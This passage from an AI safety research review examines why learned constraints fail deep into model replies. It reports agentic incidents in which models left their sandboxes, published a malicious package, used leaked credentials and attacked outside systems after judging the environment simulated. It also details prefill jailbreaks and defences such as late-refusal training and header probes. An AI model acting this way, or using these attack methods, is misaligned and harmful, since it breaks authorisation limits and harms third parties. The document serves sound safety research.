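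The model could therefore work out that it had no permission, but it almost never tried. In replays of key moments, it questioned ownership or authorisation in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time. Adding further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. The model acted against the site in about 67% of replays with that evidence and 69% without it. A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of those actions were limited to reading. A firmer note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

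In this case the constraint looks more absent than outweighed. It worked when the question of permission came up in the text, but the model acted without raising that question. Something similar happened in the destructive coding sessions, where restraint depended on the model pausing first, which it didn't always do.

### Mythos 5 and the simulated internet

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, after considerable effort to open an account there. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. Early on, the model wrote in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that the internet it had reached was probably simulated.

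The evidence for this was poor. When the researchers showed each tool result separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly labelled about 1% that way.

When questioned around the point where it committed to publishing the package, the model acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to about 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% within 200 further actions and was near zero by the time it published the package. The model had therefore recognised the possible harm before it committed, and the recognition faded afterwards. Its answers are imperfect evidence, since it acknowledged harm in 27% of them when the question promised to keep its reply private, but in 13% otherwise.

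Evidence that its target was real did not make Mythos 5 less likely to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, which suggests that the model had not merely discounted the constraint. Researchers edited the latest tool result to look more clearly real, then replayed the run from just before the model settled on its plan. The share of replays in which it said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed near 45%. In one replay, it noted that the repository looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

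With one line stating outright that the connection led to the live public internet, the model never tried to publish the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. The constraint could therefore prevent the real action, but only when the model had no reason to doubt that the connection was live. This resembles the higher threshold for refusal in smaller models with tools.

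The model's own activity also counted against the constraint. The researchers added a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and replayed the transcript from points near harmful actions.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents. It resembles how an opening that commits to complying outweighs refusal in a single reply, except that each step here is a whole action and the run lasted many hours. However, the reminder was a new instruction, and obeying a recent instruction is not quite the same as applying a learned constraint. The decay might partly reflect how quickly the model loses track of any message. Placing a harmless instruction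 at the same distances would help test this.

Evidence from the activations supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. In 44 of the 234 actions where the agent reasoned that the environment was simulated, descriptions of the activations presented it as real. Words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" could be read from the activations at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the environment being simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The researchers also looked for signs of rationalising in 2,430 answers that denied any harm, and found a stable signal in 4%. They note that a phrase like "building a justification for continuing" may just describe the answer itself. They consider all of this evidence inconclusive by itself.

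For Mythos 5, discounting and outweighing seem to have worked together. Its reasoning supplied an excuse that weakened the constraint, and the weakened constraint was not enough to stop a plan already under way. The edits can't fully separate the two, because a model that continues while saying a target "might be real" may be relying on the remaining doubt, or may continue whether or not the target is real.

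### A research model that stopped once

The third model, which Anthropic had built for internal research, lost its practice target when the test environment shut the target down. The model reached the internet, tested at length whether it was the real internet, concluded that it was a replica, and attacked a neighbouring system. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped. In July, Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign that more advanced models respond better.

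Resampling made the model's backing off look more like luck. When the researchers replayed the transcript from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, about 43% of runs would stop within 100 actions. If the decisions were strongly correlated, most runs might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

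When the researchers wrote into the model's reasoning that the situation was real, it backed off every time, and when they wrote that it was a simulation, it never did. Recognition had little effect when it was only implicit in a company's name rather than stated in the reasoning.

Reducing the pressure to finish also worked. When the researchers changed the instructions so that the model could end a broken task without penalty, it gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. In replays that began later, when it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. The new instructions didn't strengthen the constraint, so this is good evidence that the need to finish had been outweighing it, and that the pressure was easier to relieve early.

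The fourth incident, from January, supports this. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke its own practice target and tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the test prevented it from doing so. It tried to abandon the exercise seven more times during the run and broke into an outside system, without questioning in its reasoning whether it was authorised. Anthropic has assessed this incident only briefly.

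### Newer models and the role of training

To see whether newer models would do the same, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was fake. They were right, so the results can't show whether they would discount real evidence as Mythos 5 did. The tests predate the November release described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

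Anthropic found no single cause in training. Many training tasks take place in simulations, which may have taught the models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. Anthropic is more confident that leaving out certain tasks contributed. It had trained a version of Mythos 5 on some tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, where only accepting failure was rewarded. It released a version trained without those tasks, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training an intermediate version of Mythos 5 with a wider range of such tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

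## Attempts to keep the constraint active throughout a reply

Defences can help test the four hypotheses. If a change in training makes a model abandon harmful replies it would otherwise have finished, that is evidence about what was missing, though not conclusive evidence, because a defence can also add a mechanism the original model never had.

### Training on replies that change course

Qi and colleagues started from a weakness in ordinary refusal training, which can make a harmful reply rare by making only its opening unlikely. The probability of the whole reply is the probability of the opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose a model starts a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts and finishes 70% of the answers it starts. It then gives the full answer in 0.07% of attempts, but the rate rises to 70% if someone else writes the opening.

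To lower the second factor, the researchers wrote examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows, often in the middle of a sentence. Training minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability for a text, $x$ is a harmful request, $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer and $r$ is a refusal. The second term pairs harmless requests $x'$ with the answers $y'$ the model gave before this training, which discourages changes in ordinary use. In half of the examples $k$ is zero, so the refusal comes first, and in the other half $k$ is a random number from 1 to 100. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.2. The loss covers only the refusal, so the model does not learn to write the harmful opening.

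The training kept harmful replies by Llama-2-7B-Chat below 5% after prefills of up to 40 tokens. It also helped against attacks in which the attacker writes none of the reply. The success rate of attacks using text that a program had optimised to elicit agreement fell from 66% to 19% on one set of requests and from 37% to 18% on another. For attacks that sampled repeatedly under different settings, it fell from 84% to 1% and from 55% to 11%.

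The training used only 256 harmful requests, which is very few for teaching a model what counts as harmful. It more likely connected the model's existing recognition of harm to refusal at positions where that connection had been weak. This is evidence against the view that prefills work mainly because the model recognizes harm too late. It does not settle whether the original constraint was absent after the opening or only outweighed, because strengthening a weak constraint would produce the same improvement.

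Some models can become more resistant to prefill attacks without training on examples of late refusals. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a method that did not train on prefilled replies, and the average success rate of prefill attacks across five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. The rate was at most 5.5% in three of the models, so the other two must still have averaged at least 46%. In those three, it changed little as the prefill grew from 5 to 25 tokens. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues alter the model's activations during training instead of its text, randomly removing the refusal direction so that the model has to learn to rebuild its refusal without it.

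### Harmful openings hundreds of tokens long

The harmful openings used in this kind of training are at most 100 tokens long. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested much longer ones. The researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to answer harmful requests, and its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They then used the beginnings of those answers as prefills for other models.

*Any-Depth Alignment* reports that a 25-token prefill reduced refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. It searched the 50 tokens after the prefill for a refusal phrase, so a harmless reply without one counted as a failure. This result is therefore not directly comparable to the one for Llama-2, where a 20-token prefill led to harmful replies 56% of the time.

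With 500 tokens of a harmful reply already in place, the original Gemma-2-9B refused 0.4% of the AdvBench requests, and a version trained to recover from harmful openings refused 58.1%. The training therefore had some effect much deeper into a reply than its examples went, but it was much less reliable there. Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers regard as strongly aligned deep into a reply, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

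An outweighed constraint would produce a decline with depth. But the model may instead have learned a habit of refusing at positions like those in its training examples.

The researchers then tried a fix that does not change the model's weights. At intervals during the reply, a program copies the text so far, inserts the assistant header again, and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the program stops the original reply and shows the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and the reply continues. With this method, Gemma-2-9B refused 90.8% of the requests after the 500-token prefill. Claude's interface did not let the researchers insert the header directly, so they added a second assistant message containing only the word "assistant". This raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate above 95%.

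### Why harm is easier to read at the header

A second version of the defence inserts the header, reads the activations at one of the header's tokens with a probe, and stops the reply if the probe detects harm, without needing a written refusal. On AdvBench it stopped all the 500-token attacks on Gemma, and its success rate stayed near 100% in the other open models at depths of up to 2,500 tokens.

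To compare probe positions, the researchers cut harmful and harmless replies at every 25th token. They trained one set of probes on the last token of the truncated text and another on a header token inserted after it. The header probes were correct more than 99.5% of the time in every model family tested. The last-token probes were substantially less accurate.

The contents of the two positions explain part of this. The header token is always the same, so differences in its activations come from the text before it. The last token of a reply can be almost any word, and its activations also have to represent that word and prepare the next one. There is probably another reason, because inserting a newline, which is also always the same, gave a much weaker signal than inserting a header token. The model likely learned in training to choose between refusing and answering at the header, so its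 activations there combine the evidence relevant to that choice.

Any evidence of harm at the header token must come from earlier activations, where it is spread over many positions. The model could also gather this evidence at an ordinary generation step, but the weak readings at ordinary tokens suggest that it usually doesn't. This supports a form of the start-only gate in which the trigger is the header rather than the start of the reply itself. It also counts against a repeated check at every token, although a constraint could act at ordinary steps in a form that a linear probe misses.

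The study also offers some evidence for this reading from inside the model. Features linked to refusal were almost inactive throughout a harmful reply by Gemma 2, then became strongly active at the reinserted header. This was a single example, and the features came from a tool trained on the base version of the model.

Reinserting the header also ends one reply and begins another, so the model no longer has a sentence to finish. Claude 3.5 Haiku began refusing after a full stop, without a new header. Refusals after a reinserted header could therefore come from a constraint that had been active but outweighed. Inserting a break that ends the sentence without opening a new turn would help to show whether the constraint had been inactive or outweighed.

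The near-perfect detection may also be partly due to the probes learning to recognise the writer. The harmful replies used to train them and the long prefills both came from a jailbroken GPT model, while the harmless replies came from other sources. But the same confound applied to the last-token probes, which did worse. The header probe also worked when Gemma itself wrote the harmful text in response to jailbreak prompts, cutting the jailbreaks' average success rate from 76.5% to 2%.

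In some models, detecting harm at the header did not lead to refusal. The table gives average success rates for four kinds of jailbreak prompt when the check is run every 25 tokens.

| Model | No defence | Header reinserted | Header probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 98.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% |

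In Ministral, the probe could detect harm in almost every successful attack, yet the model often failed to refuse even with repeated fresh starts. More frequent checks would not fix a model like this unless they also made it more likely to refuse when it detects harm.

Fine-tuning on harmless instructions also reduced refusals much more than detection. After 50 steps, the version of Gemma trained for late refusals refused 10% of the time following a 100-token prefill, down from 90%. The header probe still detected more than 99% of the attacks after 1,000 steps.

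### Recovering from harm in the middle of a refusal

Lyu and colleagues inserted harmful passages into refusals and found that a model trained to recover from harmful openings often fails to recover when the harmful text appears later. They also prove that a model learns little from the later tokens of a refusal if the base model is already almost certain of each one. In two base Llama models, the measured probabilities of refusal tokens rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5. These results support only the weaker claim that a model learns less from later refusal tokens than from the first few.

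Their own training method inserts a 50-token harmful passage at 32 random places in a refusal. It then picks the place where the model most prefers to continue the harm, as measured by

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{T}\log p(h) - \max_{r}\frac{1}{|r|}\log p(r)$$

where $h$ is the next $T$ tokens of the harmful answer and $r$ is one of four short refusal phrases. If the model gives the harmful tokens a typical probability of 0.5 and the tokens of the best refusal phrase 0.1, $\Phi$ is about 1.6. The model then trains on writing the refusal from that place.

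The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat after three kinds of further training.

| Further training | 25 harmful tokens at a random place | 100 at a random place | 25 at the start | 100 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Recovery from the worst insertion | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

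The gap between the two kinds of attack in the second row suggests that the model had not learned a general check. Training on insertions nearly closed that gap, but it did not help with long harmful openings. In Gemma-2-9B, 100-token harmful openings succeeded 29.2% of the time after training on insertions, compared with 22.6% after training on openings.

One explanation is that the model learned to return to a refusal it had already begun, because in this training some refusal text almost always comes before the harmful passage. When the harm comes first, the model has no earlier refusal to return to. If this explanation is right, the method teaches the model to use the refusal text as a reminder rather than to assess the harm afresh at each step.

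The length of the harmful passage mattered under every kind of training. This supports the view that the constraint is outweighed, although the 100-token passages were also twice as long as those used in training. Lyu and colleagues used $\Phi$ only to choose examples. Measuring $\Phi$ at increasing depths, before and after training, would show directly how the balance between continuing and refusing changes.

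The scoring is a weakness. An attack counted as a failure if any phrase from a list of refusals appeared in the next 50 tokens, and the model was trained to produce a refusal full of such phrases. A reply that apologised and then returned to the harmful instructions would count as safe, and Tian and colleagues' fine-tuned code model often replied this way.

### Harmful continuations that remain available

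Even when training makes refusal by far the most likely continuation, a harmful one may still rank just below it. *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, found that models trained on late refusals keep harmful tokens among their lower-ranked candidates. An attacker who controls token selection can extract harmful content from these models.

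The usual training loss is a likely reason, because it pushes a wrong token down only in proportion to that token's probability. Suppose that after a harmful opening, a refusal token has reached 97% and a harmful token is second with 2%. The gradient on the harmful token's score is only 0.02, so training barely pushes it down any further, and the token can stay second, ahead of tens of thousands of harmless alternatives.

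The paper argues that training should match the order of the candidates as well as their probabilities. Its method, PRESTO, adds a training term that limits the model's attention to the harmful opening. Under the stronger attack, this improved the average StrongREJECT score by a factor of up to 4.7 across three open models. StrongREJECT measures how much help a harmful answer gives.

This fits well with the constraint being active but outweighed. Training on late refusals strengthens the tendency to refuse but leaves the competing tendency to continue largely intact, whereas limiting attention to the opening weakens the tendency to continue, which comes from the opening. Kwon's reduction of attention to the prefill worked in a similar way without any training.

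### Suppressing the harmful path

In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) intervene on both sides of the competition while the model is replying. They tested base models in the Qwen3.5 family on 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks, such as managing a film's crowdfunding campaign.

One method first lets the model begin its answer and estimates which sparse autoencoder features contributed most to that opening. The model then generates the reply again with the harmful features set to zero at every token. During the first part of the reply, the method also strengthens a fixed set of features that are active when the model writes refusals.

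In Qwen3.5-4B-Base, harmful replies fell from 90.3% to 26.3%, and clear refusals rose from 3.7% to 63.7%. Replies that collapsed into unusable text, which the study counted separately, rose only from 0.3% to 2.7%. An earlier method that only strengthened refusal features left 65% of replies harmful and made 19% collapse. Changing random features had almost no effect.

Ding and colleagues also tested the two halves of their method separately. Suppression alone turned many harmful replies into safe ones that did not explicitly refuse. Strengthening refusal alone produced more refusals but left many replies harmful. In Kwon's attention experiment, too, harmful content fell further than refusals rose. Weakening the pressure to comply and supplying a refusal appear to be separate tasks, as the hypothesis that the constraint is outweighed implies.

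This evidence about learned constraints is indirect, though, because the models were base models and the attacks used disguised requests, not prefills. Zeroing the features that support a particular text is also likely to disrupt that text even if it is harmless. Applying the same procedure to the model's harmless answers would show how much of the effect is specific to harm.

### Building a check into the text

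Another approach is to train a model to write out the repeated check as part of its output. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) divided pretraining documents into segments of about 100 words and used a small safety classifier to add a verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe", after each one. They followed each unsafe verdict with a token that ends the text. Later training on conversations kept the same format, so the model learned to judge its own replies as it wrote them and to stop when the verdict was unsafe.

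In an invented medical world where a model could learn which compounds cause which outcomes, adding verdicts protected against prefill attacks better than removing harmful data did. After texts that explained how to cause harm were removed, the attacks still succeeded 30.6% of the time, because the model could work out the answers from harmless facts. With the verdicts added, they succeeded 7.6% of the time, and accuracy on safe questions was slightly higher, at 75.0% compared with 73.5%. Adding verdicts also made prefill attacks less successful in models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on real text.

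This shows that training can give a model something like a repeated check, and it suggests that ordinary models lack an equally effective one. Practising the verdicts may also improve the model's general sense of what is unsafe, so the result doesn't show that the verdicts themselves cause the benefit. Blocking them while the model replies would help separate the two explanations. Each verdict also comes only after its segment, which may be too late if the harmful content fits into 100 words.

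Tool calls are often shorter than that. *Any-Depth Alignment* suggests inserting a header just before an agent acts and checking the activations there, but leaves this to future work. Its probes were trained on long passages of harmful text, so they might not detect a short call whose harm depends on the user's purpose or on a lack of permission.

### Refusing too much and losing ability

A model that can stop at any point in a reply may stop when it should not, for example while writing fiction or summarising a crime report. Peter Henderson, who helped develop the training on late refusals, told O'Regan (2025) in *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that the choice was a careful balancing act. His colleague Prateek Mittal called deeper alignment necessary but not sufficient.

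The measured costs vary a good deal.

| Defence | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on late refusals | Llama-2-7B-Chat | General knowledge | 46.3% | 46.6% |
| Training on late refusals | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Answers preferred by a judge | 51.8% | 49.5% |
| Training on late refusals | Gemma-2-9B | Harmless requests refused | 14.0% | 12.8% |
| REINS | Qwen3.5-4B-Base | Difficult knowledge questions | 50.0% | 45.4% |
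| REINS with a gate | Qwen3.5-4B-Base | Difficult knowledge questions | 50.0% | 49.9% |

The harmless requests in the third row sound dangerous and are meant to provoke mistaken refusals. In this table, training on late refusals did not substantially increase such mistakes in Gemma, although *Any-Depth Alignment* describes the training as having that effect and reports an increase in Llama-2. Reinserting the header in Gemma triggered mistaken refusals on 6.2% of the same requests, and the header probe did so on 0.4%. These figures seem to count only interruptions by the checks, so they would be in addition to the model's own refusals. Lyu and colleagues included harmless examples in their training but report no test of mistaken refusals or general ability, which makes their gains harder to compare.

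A probe at the header also adds only about 25 milliseconds per check, while a separate safety model needs nearly 500 milliseconds to read a 10,000-token reply. The probe can't help when an attacker runs the model and turns the check off.

The gate in REINS compares the features active in the prompt with those typical of harmful requests, and applies the steering only if they are similar enough. This eliminated nearly all the loss of ability while keeping harmful replies at 26.7%. However, the gate makes the whole defence depend on recognising harm before the reply begins, as the initial check in J-Anchor does. If a conversation looks harmless at that point and turns harmful later, neither defence will intervene.

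Reasoning models may make it possible to reduce mistaken refusals while keeping a safety check late in the reply. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) train a model to explore harmful lines of reasoning and then return to a safe answer. The exploration helps the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the training also protects it when an attacker manipulates its reasoning. With this approach, the constraint has to work reliably when the model moves from reasoning to answering, but it does not need to stop every harmful thought before then.

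Making refusal more robust can conflict with keeping it easy to adjust. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training refusals in three models: on examples, on examples with written reasoning, and on preferences. None of them spread refusal over many components while also preserving general ability and keeping refusals correctable with small, targeted edits. When refusal depends on only a few components, attackers can easily remove it, but developers can also easily correct mistaken refusals.
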